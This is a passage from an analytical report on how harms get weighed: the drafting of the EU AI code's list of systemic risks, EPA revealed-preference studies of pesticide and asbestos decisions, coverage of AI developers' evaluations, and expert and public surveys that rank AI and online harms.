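CDT also found gaps in each of the other laws the drafters had named. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. How the GDPR applies to AI models was still under discussion, and European data protection authorities had said they would judge case by case whether a model contains personal data.

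The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover hiring software, so the drafters' argument is strong there. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot that gives worse career advice to people who write in a dialect. The chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system, so its maker has no duty under those rules to look for the problem. Even a maker that wants to look may lack the information to do so because, as CDT noted, the draft did not require developers to tell downstream businesses how they had checked their training data for bias.

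CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, likewise objected that the draft made it optional to assess discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democratic processes. CDT predicted that companies would not assess these risks. Outside assessors would not make up for this, because they only had to examine the risks the company had selected. The prediction has some support, since the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 for complying with the code listed only the four compulsory systemic risks. However, that is one company's summary, and a developer can identify further risks for each new model.

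The draft put environmental risks on the same optional list as privacy, so CDT overstated its case when it wrote that the draft omitted them altogether.

Other critics thought the compulsory list was still too long. *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The company, which hosts openly available models, argued that without an established scientific method for assessing this risk, large developers could produce something that looked like an assessment, but small and open ones could not. The drafters kept loss of control on the list. Hugging Face's point about cost applies whether or not the scenario is plausible, because assessing a compulsory risk costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one.

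### How far the final text met the critics

The drafters did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list, but they changed the text around it. Companies "will draw upon" the examples of other risks when they compile their candidates, which is firmer than "potential consideration". The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, also adds "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk that developers take into account. The drafters also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the list of examples.

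The critics therefore secured a firmer duty for companies to consider rights, but companies do not have to assess them in full, because they can still decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

The chairs kept their view of the law. In the statement they published with the final text, they asked the Commission to say clearly that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, which would give both sides another chance to move a category.

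### Who held the pen

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts in four working groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing systemic risks, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. The AI Office chose all thirteen for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests in the matter. It also aimed for a balance of gender and geography, and gave the thirteen legal advice.

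Many other people could comment. The chairs received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. According to the European Commission (2025), about 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of member states, took part in the working groups and in workshops for AI developers. The workshops gave companies a separate channel. Civil society groups were also members of the working groups. CAIDP belonged to three of the four, including Samwald's, but it still found out in March that the assessment of rights risks had become optional, so membership did not give it a veto.

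In a note in the second draft, the AI Office also suggested that parts of the list of risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for companies that sign the code and those that don't. If it had moved those parts, officials would have decided those categories instead of independent experts.

### Two decisions by governments

Governments can also change the order of harms without publishing drafts. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the change as a way to protect citizens and national security.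 The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. If so, its priorities changed less than the new name suggests.

That explanation is about the job of one institute. A government can leave bias to its equality regulator and still care about it a great deal.

The US government gave a different kind of reason. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan argued that AI systems should be free from ideological bias and should respect free speech. The White House thought some of the attention to these subjects was itself harmful, and was not leaving them to another agency.

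This is better evidence of values than the British decision because it puts free speech ahead of protection from misinformation, though it doesn't show by how much. People with quite different politics can share the underlying worry. CDT Europe, which wanted more protection against discrimination, also warned that definitions of disinformation often depend on ideology and that companies might suppress legitimate speech while looking for disinformation.

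### Choices left to companies

Far fewer people decide inside a company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. When OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, the public saw a finished document with a short explanation. Critics of the EU code, by contrast, had almost four months between the third draft and the final text, and got some of the wording changed.

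The EU code does little to open these internal decisions to outsiders. A signatory must say whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to go ahead with a model, and if so by what process, but it may answer that they have none.

In 2024, Carsten Orwat and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology examined the AI Act's approach to risk and identified several value judgements that the Act delegates to different actors. Fundamental rights can be interpreted in more than one way, so someone has to choose a concept of fairness, for example, before anyone can measure the risk to it. The table below applies their list to the EU code.

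| Choice | Who makes it under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Which concepts define a risk | The chairs, within the AI Act's definitions |
| How to measure and combine harms | The company, which may use a score, a matrix or a probability distribution |
| How to balance conflicting values | Mostly the company, which reports how its model should prioritise different principles |
| How much risk is acceptable | The company, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office |
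| What goes into a technical standard | European standards bodies, whose standard may eventually take over from the code |

Orwat and colleagues worry that such choices may lack democratic legitimacy. The chairs made the disputed choice about discrimination in public. Companies make most of the decisions that come closest to setting weights, such as how to combine harms and balance values, and outsiders see much less of them.

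Even the public part of the record is limited evidence of what the chairs thought. They warned in December that they might not yet have got round to revising the unchanged passages, so the survival of discrimination in the second draft is only weak evidence that they wanted to keep it. Its removal in March is stronger evidence of their intentions, because they explained it. But the removal doesn't show how serious they thought discrimination was. A drafter who thought mass discrimination was as bad as a major cyberattack would still have deleted it if they believed the Act excluded it. The chairs didn't say in any of the four versions how many people would have to lose a job to a biased model before the harm equalled that of a cyberattack.

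## What regulators' decisions and test coverage reveal

An analyst can estimate an organisation's implicit exchange rate from its choices across many decisions of the same kind, if the analyst knows what the organisation expected each option to cost and to prevent.

For public agencies, the method goes back to the economist Daniel McFadden. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1976), he studied how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. He looked for a decision rule that would have produced the agency's actual choices, including the values it implicitly placed on a route's indirect costs and benefits.

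### From decisions to an exchange rate

Suppose an agency has to decide which products to ban. An analyst lists every product the agency considered, including those it left on the market. For each one, the analyst records how many deaths the agency expected a ban to prevent, what it expected the ban to cost, and what it decided. The analyst then fits an equation:

Score = a × deaths prevented − b × cost + other considerations

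The method assumes that the agency bans a product when the score is above zero. The last term is random and stands for whatever the analyst couldn't record. The analyst then finds the values of a and b that best reproduce the decisions. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.05 per million dollars, preventing one more death raises the score by as much as cutting the cost by $10 million, so the agency has acted as if preventing a death were worth $10 million.

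The products the agency declined to ban are as important as the ones it banned. A ban that costs $2 million per death prevented shows only that the agency would pay at least that much, and the bans it rejected as too expensive give the upper limit.

### Farm workers and consumers

The best-known application to harm concerns pesticides. US law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits for each crop and to publish its analysis. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) covers the EPA's decisions from 1975 to 1989 on 19 pesticide ingredients that caused cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA banned 96 of the 245 combinations of ingredient and food crop.

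For each combination, Cropper and colleagues recorded the EPA's estimates of cancer risk to people who apply the pesticide, people who mix it, and people who eat the food. They also recorded farmers' expected losses in the first year of a ban, whether the pesticide harmed reproduction or marine life, and which interest groups had commented. Bans were more likely when risks were higher and less likely when farmers stood to lose more, so the EPA weighed risks against farmers' losses.

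However, the EPA's decisions imply that it valued preventing one cancer case at about $35 million (in 1986 dollars) among people who applied pesticides, nearly 600 times the $60,000 implied for people who ate food treated with them.

The $35 million figure depends heavily on the assumed number of applicators. The coefficient for applicators' risk is 0.00067 for each cancer case per million people exposed over a 35-year working life. To convert this to one case a year, Cropper and colleagues multiply it by 35 and by a million, then divide by the number of applicators, which they assume is 10,000. The result is about 2.3, and dividing it by the cost coefficient, 0.066 per million dollars, gives about $35 million. But they write that the number of applicators ranges from a few dozen to a few thousand, depending on the crop. With 1,000 applicators, the same decisions would imply $355 million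 per case.

The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error on the $35 million is $19.5 million, so the true figure could plausibly be close to zero or above $70 million. The effect of consumers' risk was statistically significant in only one of the three main versions of the model. The ratio of 600 is therefore unreliable, though a large gap in favour of applicators is likely.

Part of the gap may reflect values. The typical applicator faced an extra lifetime cancer risk of about one in 100,000 from a given use, compared with 2.3 in 100 million for a consumer. Officials may think it worse to impose a large risk on a few people than a tiny risk on everybody. Applicators are also easier to identify as victims.

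But officials may have disbelieved the estimates for consumers. The EPA calculated dietary risk as if every crop carried the maximum legal residue. It therefore estimated that the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancer cases a year through macadamia nuts alone, although most of the residue disappears before anybody eats the nuts. If officials privately thought that the real number of dietary cases was 1% of the published number, the implied value per real case would be $6 million instead of $60,000. This is the same identification problem as before, because the decisions alone can't show whether officials gave dietary cases little weight or thought the risk was low.

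Risks to consumers did affect some later decisions. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a University of Maryland thesis, examined 2,722 pesticide uses that the EPA reviewed under a later law and found that dietary health risks influenced the agency's actions to reduce people's exposure.

### One agency under three laws

*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) extended the method to asbestos products and toxic air pollutants. The comparison is useful because the same agency made all the decisions under laws that treated cost differently.

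| EPA decisions | How the law treated cost | Implied value of preventing one cancer case (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in 39 products | The EPA had to weigh it | $49 million |
| Pesticides, for applicators | The EPA had to weigh it | $51.5 million |
| Air pollutants, before a 1987 court ruling | The EPA was not supposed to consider it | About $15 million |
| Air pollutants after the ruling, where someone faced a lifetime risk above one in 10,000 | The court enforced the prohibition | Over $200 million |

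The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to protect the public from these pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", whatever the cost. Yet until 1987 cost clearly affected the limits the EPA chose, and the value it implicitly put on preventing a cancer case was the lowest of the four. A federal appeals court then ruled that the agency could consider cost only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. After the ruling, the implied value rose about fifteenfold for the most dangerous sources and stayed at $15 million for the others.

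Even $200 million may be too low for those sources. Van Houtven and Cropper could not rule out that cost had no effect on these decisions. If it had none, there is no finite exchange rate between money and lives, and the EPA was giving safety lexical priority over money. Either way, the change came from a court order, and there is no reason to think that officials began to value lives fifteen times as much.

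The estimated $49 million per cancer case prevented is the threshold that best separates the asbestos uses the EPA banned from those it allowed, and the model predicts 87% of the decisions correctly. The EPA banned asbestos in one type of drum brake lining, at about $100,000 per case, and in automatic transmission parts, at $500 million per case, though the whole transmission ban would have cost only $200,000. It allowed asbestos diaphragms, where a ban would have cost $10.8 billion per case. Even without adjusting for inflation, the $49 million threshold is well above the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation now uses as the value of preventing a death.

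These estimates compare cancer with money, but the pesticide model also gives an exchange rate between two harms. Evidence that a pesticide harmed reproduction raised the chance of a ban by about as much as one extra cancer case a year among applicators. This looks like the kind of weight that safety frameworks leave unstated. But the data record only whether a pesticide had such effects, not how many miscarriages or birth defects it caused, so the rate can't give a weight per miscarriage or birth defect. The estimate also depends heavily on how the pesticides were coded. In the 1992 data, 46% of the banned uses were coded as harmful to reproduction, compared with 92% of the same uses in the 1996 data. The estimated effect was marginal in the first paper and strong in the second.

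### What a year of life costs in different sectors

A simpler approach skips the model and compares what different safety measures cost. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 in injury prevention and $2.8 million in the control of toxic substances.

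Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who had supervised the research, then used 185 of the measures to estimate that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by spending the same money differently. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". Many readers took the figures as proof that regulators put an absurdly high value on preventing deaths from pollution.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling found that nine of the ten most expensive measures in the original study were toxin controls, and that regulators had put none of the nine into effect. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life, had never even been proposed. The EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, and since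 no money was being spent on measures that were never implemented, none could be redirected from them to save lives elsewhere.

The original study also listed some measures more than once. Arsenic controls at glass plants appeared twice, at $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, because two analysts had reached different estimates.

Heinzerling also objected that the studies counted only years of life as a benefit. Toxic chemicals can damage the lungs, the nervous system and fertility, and they harm ecosystems. A measure that prevents one death and 1,000 cases of nerve damage would look no better than one that prevents only the death. The studies also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year saved 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. Discounting lowers the measured benefit of toxin controls in particular, because cancer usually takes decades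 to develop.

Discounting can't explain the whole gap between sectors. At 5%, a death 30 years away counts for a little under a quarter of a death today, so removing the discount would cut the calculated cost of preventing it by a factor of about four, but the median toxin control cost almost 150 times as much as the median medical measure. The unquantified benefits could explain much more of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

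Among the options available, preventing deaths from toxic substances tended to cost far more per year of life saved than preventing deaths through medicine. This difference doesn't show what regulators were willing to pay. They rejected the most expensive measures, which suggests that they had a limit.

Van Houtven and Cropper's method counts a rejected measure as a rejection, so Heinzerling's objection about unadopted measures does not weaken their estimates. A ban that a court later struck down, such as the asbestos ban, is still evidence of what the agency wanted. But the objection about missing benefits does apply to their estimates. Their air pollution model includes only cancer, so if the EPA also hoped to prevent lung disease, part of the $15 million per cancer case was for that.

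### Spending and public concern

In 1987, the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, in which its officials compared 31 environmental problems. For each problem, they separately assessed the risk of cancer, other risks to health, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as damaged materials and poor visibility (Morgenstern, 1987, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*). They did not try to add the four together.

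According to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, the study noted that the agency's programmes reflected public sentiment more closely than the measured risks. Polls found high public concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming. *Reducing Risk* (1990), by EPA's Science Advisory Board, followed up the study. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the board similarly concluded that funding was closer to public opinion than to scientific assessments.

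The officials measured the risk that remained after existing controls, so the study doesn't establish that the EPA gave extra weight to the harms people feared most. Suppose that spending a billion dollars a year on waste sites cuts deaths from 500 to 20. The officials would record a small problem with a large budget, even though the budget is the reason the problem is small.

The study also left out how easily the EPA could reduce each risk, whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily, and whether the agency had the power to act. For example, the EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air pollution, so its low spending on that problem is poor evidence that it gave the problem a low weight.

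It is also unclear whose weights the budget reflected. Morgenstern, who directed the EPA's policy analysis office, writes that legislation largely drove the agency's priorities, and that nine major statutes gave it more goals than it could afford to meet. If voters worried about waste dumps and Congress responded with a law, the EPA's spending would follow public concern whatever its officials thought. Those officials also had no agreed way to weigh different harms against each other. Morgenstern writes that they did not know whether to care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or a higher rate of stomach illness now.

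### What AI developers test and publish

Nobody has a record of AI decisions comparable to the EPA's files on pesticides. The closest large dataset covers what developers and outsiders publish about their tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. It scored each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means the report or source has nothing on the subject, and 3 means it has enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation properly.

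Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The way the researchers found their sources probably explains part of this gap. They searched for outside studies subject by subject, so they included a privacy study because it tested privacy, but they included developers' release reports whether or not those covered any of the seven subjects.

The scores also differ between subjects. The table gives averages for four large developers' release reports.

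| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

It isn't safe to treat these scores as value weights, which would imply that Meta cares much more about the environment than about bias and that Anthropic doesn't care about the environment at all. Reuel and colleagues gave credit on environmental impact for details of hardware and resource use, which a developer can often take from its own records. But somebody has to design a good test for bias, and several of the ten people they interviewed at AI developers said that good tests for many of these harms don't exist.

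Coverage can also change while the harm stays the same. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. On this account, companies kept quiet about the harm because other people give it weight.

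The trend for bias is less clear. Its score fell from 1.5 to 0.32 between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. One interviewee did describe bias as a low priority, which the company downplayed in the current political climate. The same interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Sensitive content gets the most attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. These explanations concern how a harm affects the company, which may be quite different from how it affects the victims.

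The labour category is the clearest case of a harm that people consider important but don't report. Only 8% of release reports mentioned it, yet one interviewee called it "of the highest importance".

A company may also run tests that it never publishes, and some questions need far more testing than others. One meter can measure how much electricity a training run used, but 1,000 test prompts may not be enough to show whether a model is biased in Swahili. Someone who counted tests would conclude that a developer cared much more about bias than energy use, even if the developer cared about both equally.

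The study also cannot show how these harms compare with the ones that safety frameworks put first. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because those evaluations dealt with subjects like biosecurity. Their searches ended in October 2025, so the scores leave out every model released since then.

### The assumption of consistency

Regulators' decisions can reveal a practice that contradicts the rules. The EPA's decisions before 1987 showed that it considered cost when it limited toxic air pollutants, although the text of the Clean Air Act suggested that it did not. Similarly, a record of releases and delays could show what an AI developer means in practice when it promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

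But an exchange rate estimated from decisions describes the decision-maker only if every decision was based on the same weights. The EPA had five administrators during the years the pesticide study covers. Suppose one official would pay up to $10 million to prevent a cancer case and another up to $100 million. A model fitted to both sets of decisions might give $40 million, which is neither official's limit, and would treat their disagreement as random error.

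Analysts can test for some kinds of inconsistency by splitting the data, as Van Houtven and Cropper did for decisions before and after the 1987 ruling. Van Houtven and Cropper also tested whether the EPA always banned a pesticide above a certain level of individual risk and weighed costs only below it. They kept the simpler model, in which the agency always weighs costs, because the test statistic for the rule with cut-offs was 7.80, just short of the 7.82 needed to reject the simpler model. The evidence therefore hardly distinguishes an agency that always weighed costs against risk from one that ignored costs when the risk was high enough.

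The study may also include fewer than 245 separate decisions. For 14 of the 19 pesticide ingredients, the EPA reached the same final decision on every crop. If officials were judging each ingredient as a whole, the number of separate decisions is closer to 19 than to 245.

AI developers would be harder to study, since they rarely publish the harm they expect from a release or the losses they expect from delaying it. An analyst with full access to the files of a company that released five models a year would still need 49 years to collect 245 decisions. Pooling decisions from ten such companies would cut that to about five years, but would produce a single exchange rate for companies that probably don't share one.

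## What experts and the public say when asked to rank harms

AI developers have made too few comparable decisions for anyone to infer how much weight they give one harm relative to another, but researchers can ask people directly. Surveys are quick and can cover harms that no regulator has ruled on. However, respondents face no consequences for their answers, and those answers can change with the wording of the question.

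### How AI experts ranked 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. The study's severity scale implies several different prices for a death. According to the question MIT FutureTech published, experts estimated how likely each level of harm is over the next five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are ("business as usual"). They then did so again, assuming that everyone makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

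The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, plus environmental harm.

| Risk | Experts in this field | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
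| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | Below 3.44 | 17% | 12% |

(The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. It names the wrong risk as the experts' top concern, but these two figures are consistent with the study's published results.)

The order within the top five means little because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. By comparison, mitigation lowered the mean for every risk by at least 0.36 points.

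The ranking also depends on the statistic used. Environmental harm is outside the top five by mean severity and ranks below false information, but experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. Somebody who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes would therefore rank environmental harm above false information.

With mitigation, experts gave only five risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. They gave each of the other risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, a chance between about 5% and 10%.

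The last three are not among the EU code's four specified risks or OpenAI's Tracked Categories. This is partly because these frameworks are built around what a model can do, and its electricity use is not a capability. Saeri and colleagues likewise argue that technical safeguards on models cannot resolve problems that arise from market structure. The mismatch is therefore good evidence that frontier frameworks leave out risks that experts take seriously, but weaker evidence that their drafters think those risks matter less.

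The environmental result is also among the least certain. It comes from the smallest group of experts, and it isn't clear what catastrophe they had in mind. The rubric's environmental column requires continent-scale devastation, but the expert comment that Saeri and colleagues quote is about energy use and pressure on resources. Some experts may have been thinking of financial losses above $100 billion, which also count as catastrophic.

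Mitigation seems to help with some risks more than others. Experts estimated that it would remove over half of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, but only about 30% of the chance from environmental harm. Each expert had to imagine the mitigations, so the difference may reflect different imagined policies. The study also didn't cover the cost of the mitigations, so a funder can't use it to work out where a million dollars would prevent the most harm.

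### Forecasts with the values built in

The severity ratings are mostly forecasts. The rubric fixes how large a privacy breach counts as "severe", so experts can only estimate how likely such a breach is. An expert who thinks privacy matters enormously cannot express that in this part of the study. The people who wrote the rubric therefore made most of the value judgements.

Experts did have to make some value judgements where the rubric gave no guidance. Commenting on unequal performance across groups, one expert described a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths, or only those beyond what would happen under the most likely alternative, perhaps a costly blood test that the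 same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Counting all of them might give hundreds of deaths a year, while counting only the additional ones might give none.

Experts who agree on the facts can also rate the severity of job losses differently, depending on whether they subtract the benefits to other people. PPC Land quotes an expert who imagined 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000, losing a year's work to AI. The expert argued that this is already substantial harm, even if everyone else benefits. The designers lose $10 million in total, but an expert who subtracted their customers' savings might put the net harm close to zero.

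The list of 24 risks also mixes harms with causes of harm. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, described competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a company rushes out a model that then leaks medical records, the same leak could count under competitive dynamics, security vulnerabilities and loss of privacy. Privacy could rank below competitive dynamics even if every bad outcome of the race between companies were a privacy breach, so readers can't infer the relative weight of two harms from the ranking when one entry causes another.

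Each risk also had its own panel, since experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. This would not affect the ranking if all the panels exaggerated equally, but it would distort the ranking if people who study weapons exaggerate more than people who study discrimination. The study's results don't show which is the case. The probabilities are also becoming outdated, since the final round was in November 2025.

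The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This conclusion would hold even if 10% were a large overestimate, because 2% would still be alarming. It also doesn't depend on the exact order of the risks.

### A simpler question and a different order

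The study also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the most popular choice got only about twice that.

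Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been more salient, or that experts care about things the rubric doesn't fully capture. The second explanation fits overreliance well. The study's definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the rubric's ten columns measures loneliness. An expert who expected AI companions to make 100 million people lonelier could therefore struggle to justify a severity rating above "minor".

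Neither ranking is obviously the better guide. The severity question makes experts think about probabilities and outcomes one at a time, but it misses anything the rubric doesn't cover. The question about top concerns has no such limit, but the answers don't show whether people chose a risk because it is likely, severe, or recently in the news.

### What people in eight countries would fine

Surveys of the public can ask about values more directly. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Participants imagined seeing harmful posts, such as one that compared people from a certain country to insects. For each post, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook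 should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any number. They also rated how upsetting the post was on a five-point scale.

The two methods gave very different gaps between harms. On the five-point scale, American participants rated images of child exploitation 1.9 times as high as "engagement abuse", which mostly means clickbait. When they answered in money, the ratio was almost 15. In every country, severity measured in money rose roughly exponentially with rank, so the gap between the worst and second-worst harms was far larger than the gap between the two mildest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a simple ranking can lead platforms to give too little attention to the worst content.

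This is strong evidence that a five-point scale understates the differences between the most upsetting harms, because people who have already answered "extremely upsetting" can't rate a worse harm any higher. But neither ratio is a usable weight. The 1.9 depends on numbering the answers from 1 to 5. If they were numbered from 0 to 4, the same answers would give a ratio of 2.5.

The 15 depends on how the researchers made currencies and incomes comparable. They rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 550,000. This preserves the order of each person's answers but not the ratios between them. Someone whose fines range from $100 for a spammer to $200 for a child abuser gets the same two scores as someone whose fines range from $1 to $1 million.

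Countries agreed fairly well about the mildest and most severe harms and disagreed about those in between. For 18 of the 66 types of content, the highest and lowest country ranks were at least 33 places apart. The gap was 45 places for the sexualisation of minors and for depictions of self-injury. Part of this pattern is to be expected, because a harm can be near the top of the overall ranking only if most countries put it there. But a gap of 45 places out of 66 is too large to dismiss, even with only about 100 ratings per item in each country. A global company that applies one order of severity everywhere will be applying one that many of its users reject.

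In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), the same research team studied why people find some harms worse than others. They interviewed 52 people and had them sort cards describing harmful content. They identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions of severity: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere.

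The Delphi rubric relies most on scale, which is only one of the eight factors. Its privacy column, for example, leaves out intent and vulnerability, although most people would probably think a leak worse if its victims were children and the leaker meant to humiliate them. A framework that sets severity only by the number of victims is therefore likely to rank harms differently from the public, although it will be much easier to apply consistently.

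### Where the public and AI experts differ

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. The two groups were about equally worried about some harms. In each, 55% were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI, and 66% of the public and 70% of experts were that concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it. But more of the public than of the experts were that concerned about job losses (56% compared with 25%) and about AI weakening the connections between people (57% compared with 37%).

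Experts may have expected fewer people to lose their jobs, or expected their own jobs to be safe, so the gap on unemployment doesn't show that they care less about it. The equal figures for bias are just as hard to interpret, because a member of the public who thinks bias is rare but outrageous could tick the same box as an expert who thinks it is common and moderately bad. The answers also date from 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since.

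A conjoint study separates values from forecasts better. It shows people complete packages of features and infers each feature's importance from the packages they prefer, a kind of revealed preference with hypothetical choices. Kimon Kieslich, Birte Keller and Christopher Starke used this method in *Artificial intelligence ethics by design* (2022), asking 1,099 people in Germany about an imaginary AI system that detects tax fraud. The packages varied in explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and the machine's autonomy.

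On average, participants gave the seven principles roughly equal importance, but the researchers also found groups of respondents with substantially different priorities. The average may therefore describe very few respondents, which weakens the support it seems to give to the equal weights that many scoring schemes use by default.

The result may not apply to other uses of AI either. A tax authority already knows most people's incomes, so privacy may seem less important there than in an app that listens to conversations at home.

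### Rankings by people who had time to think

Most survey answers are quick. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a slower method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began to develop in the 1990s. Experts first define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths and how well scientists understand the risk. They then write a short summary sheet for each risk. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks, alone and in groups.

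Participants rank the risks in two ways. In the holistic procedure, they rank them directly. In the multi-attribute procedure, they state how much each attribute matters, and a formula calculates the ranking. If the two rankings are similar, the participants probably have a fairly stable view of which risks are worse.

A companion paper from 2001 tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at a fictional middle school. The two procedures gave reasonably consistent rankings, and most participants were satisfied with the results. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (2004), Henry Willis and colleagues tested the same method on 23 laypeople, who ranked ten hazards in a fictional American county, including hazards to wildlife and ecosystems. The rankings were again reasonably consistent, and participants agreed more as the exercise went on.

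In the test with risk managers, people and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about how important each attribute was. If a bus crash is worse than a bee sting for deaths, injuries and cost, everyone will rank it higher whatever weights they use. Agreement on a ranking is therefore poor evidence of agreement on weights. The risk managers agreed less about a set of risks whose attributes varied more, where one would expect weights to matter.

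The 2004 study also provides rare direct evidence of how people weigh environmental harm. Participants judged health and safety attributes more important overall than environmental ones, but they ranked some environmental attributes above some health ones. A framework that ranks every environmental harm below every injury would go further than these participants did. With only 23 participants, the study is better evidence that laypeople can do the task than of what the public as a whole would decide.

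The method couldn't be applied directly to the most extreme AI risks. A summary sheet for school bus accidents can give the number of deaths in a typical year, but a sheet for loss of control over an AI model would have to give a range so wide that the ranking might depend mostly on which end each participant believed. The method would work better for privacy breaches and biased decisions, which have already happened many times.

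### How splitting a category changes its weight

People tend to give a harm more weight when a list divides it into parts. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt demonstrated this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988). They presented the same objectives in more or less detail and found that the parts of an objective together received more weight than the objective did as a single item.

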